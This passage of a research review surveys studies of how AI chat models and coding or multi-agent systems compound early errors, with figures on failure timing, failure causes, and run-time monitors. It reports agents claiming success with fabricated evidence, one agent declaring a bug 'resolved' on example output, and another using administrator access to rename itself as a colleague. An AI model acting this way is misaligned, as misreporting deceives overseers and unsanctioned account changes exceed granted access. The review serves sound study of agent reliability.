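The claim about training has held up less well. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to answer a split request as they would answer the complete one. Small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then reached 92–100% of their single-message scores. The training gave them no information about individual users. The gap does not seem to be a fixed limit for small models, but it is not yet known whether the method works on the largest ones.

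Liu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the simulated user, who never challenges a wrong assumption. A real person who hears "three hours" might say at once that the snowballs are melting. Laban and Hayashi think their experiment understates the problem, because real conversations can end without all the necessary information. But a user who never corrects mistakes makes the measured drop larger, so its size in ordinary use is uncertain.

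### Removing or repairing earlier replies

If a model's own replies mislead it, they can be left out of the conversation history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real chat logs, GPT-5.2 and three smaller models, with GPT-5 judging the results. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat keeping it in full. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality modestly in the main test and made little difference in some variants. Leaving replies out works partly because 36.4% of the later requests make sense by themselves. On arithmetic problems split across messages, removing the replies also recovered part of the accuracy lost by splitting them.

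Another model checked 729 of GPT-5.2's replies and found faults carried over from earlier replies in 14.3% of them. The most common fault was continuing to follow an earlier interpretation after the user had changed the instruction. In one log, a user asked to switch to a different method of plotting data, and the model copied a setting from its old code that caused a bug in the new code.

An agent cannot discard its history so freely, because it may need to know which commands it has run and which files it has changed. The losses Li and colleagues found in Python suggest that some earlier replies are worth keeping even in chat.

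In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) cite the finding about omitted replies but try to remove only the faulty part. Their method, Loci, keeps a list of everything the user might want and a record of how the assistant interpreted each exchange. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci considers each remaining possibility. If that possibility were correct, every recorded constraint that rules it out would have to be wrong.

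Suppose a user wants an evening flight, but the assistant records "before 6 p.m.". It also correctly records "non-stop" and "under $300", then proposes the only flight that fits all three, which the user rejects. Of the four remaining flights, two break only the time constraint, one breaks only "non-stop", and one breaks both "non-stop" and the price limit. If each record has a 90% chance of being right, a flight that breaks one constraint gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the flight that breaks two gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The full formula also allows some mistakes to be more likely than others. The weights add up to 0.252, of which the two flights that break the time constraint account for 0.162. Loci therefore gives the time record a 64% chance of being wrong, against 36% for "non-stop" and 4% for the price.

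Loci then deletes a record that is very likely wrong, asks the user about one that is moderately suspect, and otherwise leaves the records alone. Morosini and colleagues tested it on a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, food, object or place. After a wrong guess, Loci needed 46–79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative in each category. Restarting the game took about 42 extra turns on average, compared with 8 for Loci, because it throws away the good answers and can lead to the same mistake. Llama was also worse than Loci at finding its own errors. When both checked every suspect record with the user, Loci needed 41% fewer extra turns.

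These results depend on conditions that few agent runs meet. Loci needs a finite list of possible goals that includes the true one, a user whose goal stays fixed, and someone who rejects the wrong result. In the sales-database example, the owner had no reason to object because the totals matched to the cent.

### Asking before starting

A model could prevent the wrong guess by asking a question at the start, but models seldom do. Laban and Hayashi cite an analysis of chat logs in which people were 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions.

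*Ambig-SWE* (2025) measured how much a user's answers help coding agents, using real software problems with some of the details removed. Agents that could get the missing details from a user performed up to 74% better than agents that had to work without them. This gain depends on the agent first noticing that something is missing. Laban and Hayashi, who discuss an early version of this work, report that noticing remained difficult.

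Later work includes *Asking What Matters* (2026), which describes training agents to ask more useful questions about software tasks. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 100 programs to build from incomplete requirements. Each agent asks its questions first. The test then scores how well the agent understands the requirements and, separately, whether its program passes every acceptance test. The two scores help distinguish an agent that never learned what the client wanted from one that learned it but built the program badly.

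Liu and colleagues object that people usually want a provisional answer straight away. That is a fair point about chat, where a poor first draft wastes a few seconds of the user's reading time. Not asking is much riskier when an agent is about to build fifty steps of work on a guess, as in the sales-database example.

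## Coding agents in the terminal: when the error starts and when it shows

A coding agent in a terminal types commands and reads the output, so its transcript shows both what it assumed and what it could have known at the time. A study published in July 2026 used such transcripts from 1,184 failed runs to find when each stage of failure occurred. The median run made its decisive error at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16.

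The runs came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks such as setting file permissions or building a website inside a code repository. The researchers tested GPT-5 and models from the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Devstral families, each in three harnesses (OpenHands, MiniSWE and Terminus2), for a total of 21 combinations. They collected 3,843 runs and dropped more than half, including those that timed out or were incomplete. The remaining 1,794 runs cover 89 tasks and more than 63,000 steps. Pass rates ranged from 19% for Gemini in MiniSWE to 45% for GPT-5 in OpenHands.

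Claude models drafted the labels for each run. Two of four human annotators then independently reviewed every failed run and settled the final labels. Their agreement was 0.83 for the cause of failure and at least 0.94 for the timing labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both annotators started from the same draft, that may explain some of their agreement.

### Three dates in a failed run

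The researchers marked three points in each failed run:

- The decisive error is the step that settled the eventual failure. The annotators identified it in hindsight, and it is not always the run's first mistake.
- Lock-in is the point after which the run was, in the researchers' words, "empirically unrecoverable".
- The first observable failure is the first explicit sign that something has gone wrong, such as an error message.

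The steps between the decisive error and lock-in are the recovery window, when the agent could still have saved the run. The number of steps between the decisive error and the first observable failure measures how long the error stayed hidden.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing. The agent's decisive error was to take the lack of output as success, when it was still in the folder where it had started. Probably the search found no repository, so the command told the terminal to move to the folder it was already in.

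At step 6 the agent ran two Git commands to set up a branch and again saw no output. Git normally prints an error for these commands outside a repository, so the missing output should have seemed odd. The annotators placed lock-in at this step because the agent then built the whole site in the wrong folder and never went back to check. Steps 7 to 22 produced no errors. At step 23 the agent tried to save its work in Git and read that it was not in a repository. The recovery window was four steps, and the error stayed hidden for 21 steps.

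"Unrecoverable" may be too strong a word for this run, because at step 23 the agent could perhaps have found or created a repository and moved the finished pages into it. Lock-in means only that the agent did not recover afterward, so a better agent might have recovered in some of these runs well after the marked step.

### What the medians show

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first observable failure at about step 16. Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, so the typical decisive error came about a quarter of the way through.

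The median recovery window was only one step, even though the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. These figures can all be right because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Suppose three runs make their decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 12 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 13. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the windows are ten steps, one step and one step, so the median window is one step.

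The number of steps left for recovery varied widely. The decisive error left none in 39.1% of failed runs and three or more in 43.9%. In 239 runs, about a fifth, it left more than ten. The step 16 figure covers only runs that showed a visible sign.

The median can be early even if every step is equally risky. If each step carried a 9.5% chance of a decisive error, half of these errors would occur by step 7 and their mean position would be about step 10.5. The measured mean was 11.9, so the timing roughly fits a constant risk, although this simple model ignores the fact that runs end. An early error still matters more in practice because the agent has more time to build on it.

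### Causes of the decisive errors

The researchers sorted the decisive errors into nine types in three groups.

| Group | Type of error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise: acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignoring evidence against an assumption | 4.1% |
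| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Failing to carry out a reasonable strategy | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | An outside obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

An epistemic error, in this scheme, is one the agent could have avoided with information it already had but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted. Epistemic errors were the largest group in the study overall, and their share ranged from 44% for Qwen in OpenHands to 80% for Claude in Terminus2.

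A Gemini run in MiniSWE illustrates a false premise. The task was to create a shared folder at /srv/shared and control who could use it. The agent began its first command with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, and the command failed because sudo was not found. The error meant only that the program was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

The result of its next command showed that this was wrong. The agent tried to create the folder without sudo and, if that worked, to use sudo to create a user group. The terminal again reported that sudo was missing. The second step would run only if the first succeeded, so the folder must have existed by then. But the agent concluded that it could not create folders in /srv, tried another location and ended up building everything in its home directory. That directory was /root, the administrator's own,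 so the agent almost certainly had full rights from the start. Its final check found all the access rules in place because it examined the folder the agent had built rather than the one the user had asked for.

This example also shows how much the categories depend on judgement. The agent misinterpreted an error message, which has its own category at 4.4%. It also seems not to have known that small Linux systems often leave out sudo because everything already runs as the administrator, which might count as a gap in knowledge. The annotators applied the categories consistently, but the boundaries between categories are still unclear.

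The researchers conclude that coding agents fail more often because they misuse available information than because they are incapable. This counts information as available even if the agent has yet to look it up. In the Git example, the agent's location was not yet in its context window, though one short command would have revealed it. Knowing when to run such a command is arguably part of being capable. Either way, a quick check would have prevented many of these failures.

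### What agents did after lock-in

Few agents stopped after lock-in, the point at which their runs were beyond recovery. The researchers counted every later step as wasted and classified each failed run by the behaviour that took up most of those steps.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
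| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong. They kept making plausible repairs without questioning their diagnosis, and they wasted more steps than any other group. This is a common form of the fourth failure in the sales-database example, where the agent acts without correcting the premise. It is harder to tell from the other behaviours what the agents had noticed, because an agent can run a pointless check either when it suspects a fault or when it thinks it has finished.

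Fabrication appeared in 26% of failed runs, more than the table suggests, often alongside another behaviour that took up more steps. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step itself. The researchers infer that agents fabricate success in response to a failure they can't repair. The timing is consistent with this, but it may partly result from how lock-in is defined. An agent that starts inventing results has usually stopped trying to recover, so an annotator looking back for the last chance of recovery may well choose the same step.

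### How successful runs recovered

Of the runs that passed, 71% recovered from at least one error, and the other 29% showed no observable mistake. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

The researchers suggest capping the number of steps an agent spends on a repair. The medians give limited support for this, because a successful repair ends when it works, while a failed one can continue until the run ends. Hard problems also take longer to repair. It is still reasonable to check whether the diagnosis is wrong when a repair runs long, and doing so is less disruptive than stopping the run.

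Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. The agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs.

Some of that difference comes from how the comparison is set up. A successful run never locks in, so the agent can respond at any point. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first sign of the decisive error often appears after lock-in. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the sudo example, where the agent received the relevant evidence at its second step and misread it.

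### A monitor that saw only the beginning

Annotators saw the whole transcript, so the researchers also tested whether a monitor could recognise failure during a run. They cut 600 runs into 2,659 partial runs and had the monitor judge each one without seeing the rest of the run.

The monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 82% for runs that had already locked in. Its recall (the share of failures it caught) was only 18.2%, rising to 28.8% when the researchers gave it the task's requirements. The median lead time (the number of steps between an alarm and lock-in) was zero. Depending on the set-up, the monitor flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in. At this study's failure rate, 1,000 runs would include about 660 failures, and the monitor would flag about 24 to 57 of them while the agent could still recover.

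The benefit of knowing the requirements depended on the kind of error.

| Cause of failure | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Competence gap | 12% | 30% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |

A monitor can detect an obstacle in the environment from the agent's behaviour, such as repeated failed commands, but it has almost no way to detect a neglected requirement that it has no information about. The false alarm rate on early parts of successful runs stayed at 2–3%, so the monitor was not simply predicting failure for difficult tasks.

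The requirements probably help expose a false premise when it leads the agent to do something the task rules out. If the task puts the folder at /srv/shared, a monitor with the requirements can flag an agent that builds it elsewhere. The requirements would not have exposed the false premise in the sales-database example, because that premise was about the old data rather than the task.

These figures cover one monitor and agents built mostly on models from 2025. Newer agents may avoid many of the simpler errors, and a newer monitor may detect more. Other researchers train separate models to find a run's first mistake. This may not be the decisive error, because an agent can recover from its first mistake and fail later for another reason.

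### Why another study counted far fewer false assumptions

Wang and colleagues also classified failed runs in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, using their HORIZON benchmark, which covers web browsing, terminal work, database queries and a simulated two-armed robot. They lengthened tasks in controlled ways, either by combining subtasks or by adding stages that the agent could not skip. A judge model then read each failed run and chose one of seven primary causes.

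One of the seven is "false assumption". It applies when an agent assumes, without checking, that a pattern from earlier experience holds in the current task. In one web run, an agent had to find the number of reviews in a shop's records. It opened a report listing reviews by product, saw "126 records found" and answered 126, but that figure counted the rows in the report. The category also covers agents that lose track of a long chain of reasoning because they never verified its earlier parts.

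False assumptions accounted for only a small part of the failures: 1.4% of GPT-5-mini's failed web runs, 5.4% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, and 7.5% of GPT-5-mini's failed database runs. Together with forgotten constraints, they accounted for about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's across all domains. In the study of terminal runs, the figure for false premises was 30.7%.

Most of this difference probably comes from the labels. Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's, and a bad plan can follow from a false premise. HORIZON's environment category includes cases where an agent believes a command succeeded when it did not, as in the Git example. One robot run appears under misunderstood instructions, although the agent assumed the red cube was at a fixed position and reached there without checking the colour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that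 a run can show several types of failure, but their judge had to name one primary type.

Another HORIZON category, "history error accumulation", covers early mistakes that later steps reuse, such as the database table that left out the filter for deleted records. The judge gave this label to only 0.1% of failures in terminal tasks and to none elsewhere. This figure is hard to interpret because the judge could instead label the same run by its first mistake.

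The human check on these labels was small. Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs with an agreement of 0.61, while the judge's agreement with one expert was 0.84. The published shares are also not fully consistent. Wang and colleagues attribute 27.5% of all failures to false assumptions, forgotten constraints and memory limits combined, but this is higher than any average of the shares they give for GPT-5-mini (20.8%) and Claude (6.6%).

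They expect false assumptions to do more damage as tasks grow longer, because an agent treats its own intermediate results as confirmation. Success did fall steeply with length. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length and 7% at the longest. But that drop includes every kind of failure, and longer tasks also give an agent more chances to plan badly or forget a constraint. The drop therefore doesn't show whether false assumptions became more frequent or whether each one affected more steps.

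## Failed multi-agent runs that already held the contrary evidence

A false premise does less harm if the agent later comes across evidence against it and changes course. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven.

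The runs came from multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. Magentic-One produced 29 of them. Its orchestrator directs other agents to browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. Another 59 came from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a team of agents for each question. All 88 belong to Who&When, a collection of 184 failures published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The other seven come from MAD, a collection that covers several more systems. The CaptainAgent teams ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so some of these failures may be rarer in current models.

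### Tracing a fault to its origin

A separate instance of Claude annotated each run, reading it in full and filling in a 38-field form. It recorded the origin, which is the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and each later point where the agents reused the faulty material. It also recorded the symptom, which is the step where the agents give the wrong answer as final or the run ends without a final answer. The remaining fields cover detection, response, and which controls could have caught the fault.

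Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a run from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that simulates a software company. This run is not one of the 95. An agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator. Its second browser action opened the user administration page, and seven actions later it had changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two users with that name. The agent guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches without success. It then opened a private message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". It answered all 81 remaining prompts to continue by saying that it was waiting for Alex Turner.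 The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the agent's decision to alter the directory instead of searching it. The symptom was the long wait, which happened because the agent believed Alex had received the question. The directory on the screen listed two Alex Turners, and the message header showed Mike Chen's name. Both contradicted the agent's understanding of events, but it checked neither, and nothing in the run flagged a problem.

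Even here, it is debatable where the failure began. The agent kept waiting because of a belief that dates from its message, at about the seventeenth of 98 actions, and it could have written to the wrong person without renaming anything. Summaries of a run can also contain basic factual errors. *TheAgentCompany* describes the trick as renaming another user, but Wang and colleagues found in the released record that the agent had renamed itself.

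Wang and colleagues did not measure how far people would agree with Claude's annotations, and they would not be surprised if a human check changed some of the fault-type labels. People disagree on such questions too. In a similar exercise for *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators all chose the same point of failure in 73.88% of cases. Claude annotated about half of the available runs, in batches rather than at random, and Wang and colleagues left out seven very long ones.

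### Where the faults began

In the 88 Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. That is about the second step of the median CaptainAgent run, which had nine steps, and about the sixth step of a typical Magentic-One run, which had 33. The median gap between the origin and the symptom was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run.

Defining the origin as the earliest fault that contributed to the failure favours early steps. Zhang and colleagues' human labels offer a partial check. Their experts marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The origin Claude identified matched that step in 40 of the 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. The two were within one step of each other in 66% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs.

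Where Claude placed the origin of the error earlier than the experts did, the plan or the list of known facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the step the experts marked only acted on it. If correcting that assumption would have saved the run, it should have counted as the decisive error. The experts may have missed some of these assumptions because a false statement in a plan is harder to spot than the bad action that follows from it. They were also unsure of 15–30% of their labels before discussing them.

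The largest group of failures, 42% of the 95 runs, began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, not with a false premise. In 26% an agent made something up, such as the result of a look-up it had never performed. In some of these cases it gave a tool a placeholder like "path_to_local_copy" and the tool reported success. Another 11% began when an agent misread or dropped an observation. In the Who&When runs, these errors had the longest median gap between origin and symptom, at 8.5 steps, compared with five for fabrications.

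A fifth of the CaptainAgent runs went wrong before the team started, because the manager passed on a garbled task description or a different task altogether. The agents never saw the user's question, and the false premise was part of their instructions, as it was for Claude Mythos 5.

### Evidence that agents saw and did not use

In 41 of the 68 runs with contrary evidence, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already present when the fault entered, so a careful reading might have prevented the fault.

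A warning can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which HyperAgent was repairing a slider in the plotting library Matplotlib because it blocked other controls on the screen. One agent ran a test that opened an interactive window, which a person would have had to operate. The test's only output was a message about fonts. The agent still told the planner that the problem "has been resolved", then added, "The above output is just an example". The planner thanked it for the results, declared the solution tested and ended the task.

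Every run in the sample failed, so the figure of seven runs in 68 does not measure how often agents act on contrary evidence. Suppose agents met such evidence in 201 runs and acted on it in 140, of which 133 succeeded. If the other 61 runs all failed, a sample of the failures would show agents acting on the evidence in only 7 of 68 runs, even though they did so in about 70% of all 201.

Controlled tests show that agents often respond to contrary evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents, running on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, by changing the records available to them. In 22 cases, researchers altered a record so that it contradicted a condition for taking some action. The rate at which agents took the action fell by 54.5 to 70 percentage points. When the researchers instead made a decisive record unavailable, agents still acted in about half of the episodes. Agents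 seem less likely to hold back when a record is missing than when it is contradictory, which is a problem in cases like the sales database, where nothing gave the time zone. These agents also met the contradiction before they acted, so the tests don't show how agents respond after building on a belief for fifty steps.

Research on scientific agents suggests the opposite. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems such as identifying chemicals and simulating molecules. In 68% of the runs, agents gathered a result and carried on without using it, and in 71% they never updated a belief. The sample included successful runs, so it avoids the selection problem, but a language model again did the labelling. Unused evidence was most common (82%) in routine workflows, where agents could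 solve the simpler tasks reliably, so ignoring a result is often harmless.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) collected 100 cases in which agents in a simulated household had ignored a new observation, and measured what the agent believed before acting, after acting, and after seeing the result. The agent had no strong view beforehand, formed a strong and mistaken belief as soon as it acted, and barely changed that belief after the observation. The coding agent that took a command with no output for a successful one may have made the same kind of error.

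### Why a new plan can keep the old belief

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. In 17 of these, the agent at fault or its orchestrator flagged it. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or writing a new plan. No response completely removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it.

That zero follows almost entirely from how the method defines an origin. If the agents had fully repaired a fault, it would not have led to the final failure, and Claude would have had to choose another origin. But in most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin after the step the experts had labelled, that earlier step was a real error that the agents later fixed.

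In a typical failed repair, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agents fell into the same loop in a different form.

Magentic-One's design helps explain this. According to *Magentic-One* (2024), the orchestrator begins by filling a task ledger with known facts, facts to look up or work out, and educated guesses, then writes its plan from the ledger. As the work proceeds, it checks several things, including whether the team is making progress. When the work stalls, it updates the ledger and revises the plan. It can remove a false entry during this update, but a lack of progress shows only that something is wrong. Unless the orchestrator works out which entry is false, it will base the next plan on that entry too.

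For example, an agent looking for a scientific paper might have recorded its publication year as 2019 when it was 2017. It searches a journal's 2019 issues and finds nothing. It then makes a new plan and searches the author's 2019 publications, and after that the programme of a 2019 conference. Each plan would be sensible if the date were right.

The failed searches are evidence about the date as well as about the plans. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure of the date, and each search has an 80% chance of finding the paper if the date is right and no chance if it is wrong. After one failed search, its confidence in the date should fall to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10), or 64%. If the searches are independent, a second failure should lower it to 26%. By then the agent should be checking the date instead of planning a third search.

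*Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a harness meant to force this change of direction by keeping an explicit record of what the agent believes. When the agent gets stuck, the harness tells it not to repeat the failed action while its belief is unchanged, and to look for evidence that would distinguish between the competing explanations. In one example, an agent diagnosing a slow system suspected that a program was waiting for its database. The harness told it to find out whether the delay was in the database or the program, and it chose to check processor activity. After three more actions that achieved little, the agent found that processor activity had risen during the incident, revised its belief and reached the right diagnosis at step 27. This is a single case, and the processor data did not settle the exact type of fault.

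### Controls that could have reached the fault

For each run, Claude also listed the controls that could have both observed the fault and reached the state it affected, and marked the most direct one. Several controls can apply to the same run, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
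| Task terms fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stopping or escalating a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Rules that block forbidden actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
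| Keeping untrusted data separate from instructions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Saved states to restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Fixed task terms are a written statement, unchanged when the plan changes, of the result wanted, what lies outside the task, what counts as evidence of completion, and what the agent may do. In the Alex Turner run, terms that ruled out changes to the user directory would have excluded the renaming. To re-check its belief that Alex had the message, the agent would have had to read the name at the top of the conversation. A rule about stalled runs would have ended the wait after a few identical replies.

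These figures are judgements from reading the records, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with a control in place. The 74% for an independent judge also largely repeats the earlier finding that 68 runs contained contrary evidence. This figure depends on the assumption that a judge with access to the evidence would recognise its importance, but the agents in 60 of those runs had access too and still failed. Models do poorly on the related task of finding the decisive step. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried succeeded only 14.2% of the time.

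### What restoring an earlier state would change

Claude also judged whether restoring the agents to their state just before the fault began would have been enough to save the run. It judged that this would have worked in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to shared state that restoring the agents would not have reset.

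In the sales-database example, an agent restored to just before step 3 would read the same ten ambiguous rows and probably make the same guess. Restoring is more useful after a chance error, such as a misread page, that might not happen again.

However, models do not always repeat a mistake when given another attempt. Anthropic's internal research model, for example, repeated its mistake about the internet in 75% of replays. At that rate, four independent attempts would include at least one correct conclusion 68% of the time, but the system would still need a way to identify the correct attempt.

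The same need for detection probably explains why saved states reach only one run in the table, although restoring would have been enough in 35. A saved state cannot show that anything is wrong, so another control must first find the fault and where it started.

Even 35 may be too high for agents that work on live systems. None of the 95 runs affected outside systems, but in the Alex Turner run, restoring the agent would not have undone the account's renaming.

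Removing the first fault would not save every run either, because in 34 of the 95 a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. Eight of these second faults came from the harness. Wang and colleagues searched the full set of 58 Magentic-One runs and found that the model provider's content filter had cut off the orchestrator in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Zhang and colleagues had labeled an agent other than the orchestrator as the one at fault in 21 of the 25.

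A correct start may not be enough for an agent to succeed. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. In routine workflows, one or two of these steps raised the success rate. In three harder areas, including identifying unknown chemicals, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run.

### Narrative lock-in

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from failures, while *Let It Go*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from a suspected cause. This is "narrative lock-in", in which an agent mistakes a fluent and self-consistent explanation for established fact. The explanation becomes part of the agent's working record and affects how it reads later evidence, makes plans and chooses actions. Corrections from the user, critic models and the agent's own reflection often fail to dislodge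 it, because they may rest on the same false premise.

The researchers designed experiments to trigger lock-in in eight task domains with four models, and they report that they could reproduce and measure it. This supports the idea that lock-in is a real tendency rather than a pattern people read into failed runs.

*Let It Go* also introduces an external overseer called Nexus, which has three parts. An Observer logs what the agent does, a WorldMap keeps a structured record of the state of things outside the agent, and a Mentor compares the agent's claims with the evidence and intervenes when they do not match. In the Alex Turner run, the Observer would have logged a message to Mike Chen, and the Mentor could have compared this with the agent's claim to be waiting for Alex. With Nexus, agents persisted less in their errors and recovered better. *Let It Go* calls these results preliminary,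 but they do test something close to the independent judge that Wang and colleagues assessed but did not try out. Such an overseer needs records that do not depend on the agent's own account, because if the log had repeated the agent's statement that it had asked Alex, the Mentor would have found nothing wrong.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes a similar failure, "premature commitment", in which an agent settles on one reading of the evidence early and spends the rest of the run defending it. The proposed warning sign is early convergence in the model's internal activity across repeated runs of the same task. This convergence suggests that the runs will follow the same path, but it cannot show whether that path is right. Repeated runs of the sales-database task, for example, might well converge by step 3 on the belief that the times are local.

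## Experiments on how an early error affects later steps

In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, later faults followed early ones, but this doesn't prove that the early faults caused the later ones. A hard task could have produced both. Researchers can separate these explanations by setting the early part of a run themselves and watching what the model does next.

### A running sum with planted errors

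*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on keeping a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user supplies a word, and the model adds that word's number to the total and replies with the new total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

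The following example takes its values from the paper's sample prompt and adds an invented slip at the second turn.

| Word | Value | Correct total | Total after a slip at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| coach | −31 | 57 | 67 |
| doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 |
| cable | −32 | −39 | −29 |

The slip makes every later total wrong by 10, but the additions at turns 3 and 4 are correct. Turn accuracy, the measure that matters here, counts them as correct because it compares each answer with the model's previous one. An inherited error doesn't lower turn accuracy, but a new error would, such as answering 5 instead of 3 at turn 3.

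All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on. This could have been caused by the growing length of the prompt or by the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and chose what share would be wrong. When every replacement answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, which they attribute to length. As they raised the share of wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, an effect called self-conditioning. They plot the size of this effect for each model but don't give a single overall figure.

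Task difficulty cannot explain the result, because the researchers chose where to put the errors. But they varied the share of errors across the whole history, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a single early error does. One wrong answer among the first 99 would be an error rate of about 1%.

Two papers from 2026 measured similar effects in other tasks. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy drops by 10–42% when the context contains one earlier wrong answer and by 24–62% when it contains five. Models often repeated the wrong answers they had seen, even though the researchers had picked these at random from multiple-choice options. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models scored 6.1 percentage points lower when they saw their own failed program than when they tried again without it. Adding a similar amount of code from other, solved tasks did not lower scores,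 so the extra length did not cause the drop. The drop appeared in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not in those with 7 billion.

### Model size, reasoning and a shorter history

In the running-sum task, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length. Their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. According to one caption in the paper, larger models self-condition more, though part of that may be because they start from a higher accuracy and have further to fall.

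Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the way models learn to predict text. After a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains correct examples for the model to imitate.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models tested with thinking mode on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning, so they presumably recalculated the total from the words and dictionary still in the prompt. Their training may also have helped, since it rewards correct results rather than likely continuations.

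Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step still self-conditioned when the researchers filled the history with computer-generated reasoning. When asked to check their previous total before each addition, Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Trimming the history worked better. Gemma3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. Trimming suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs. However, it also removes the evidence of earlier errors, so a model that sees only −29 in the example above cannot discover that the total should be −39.

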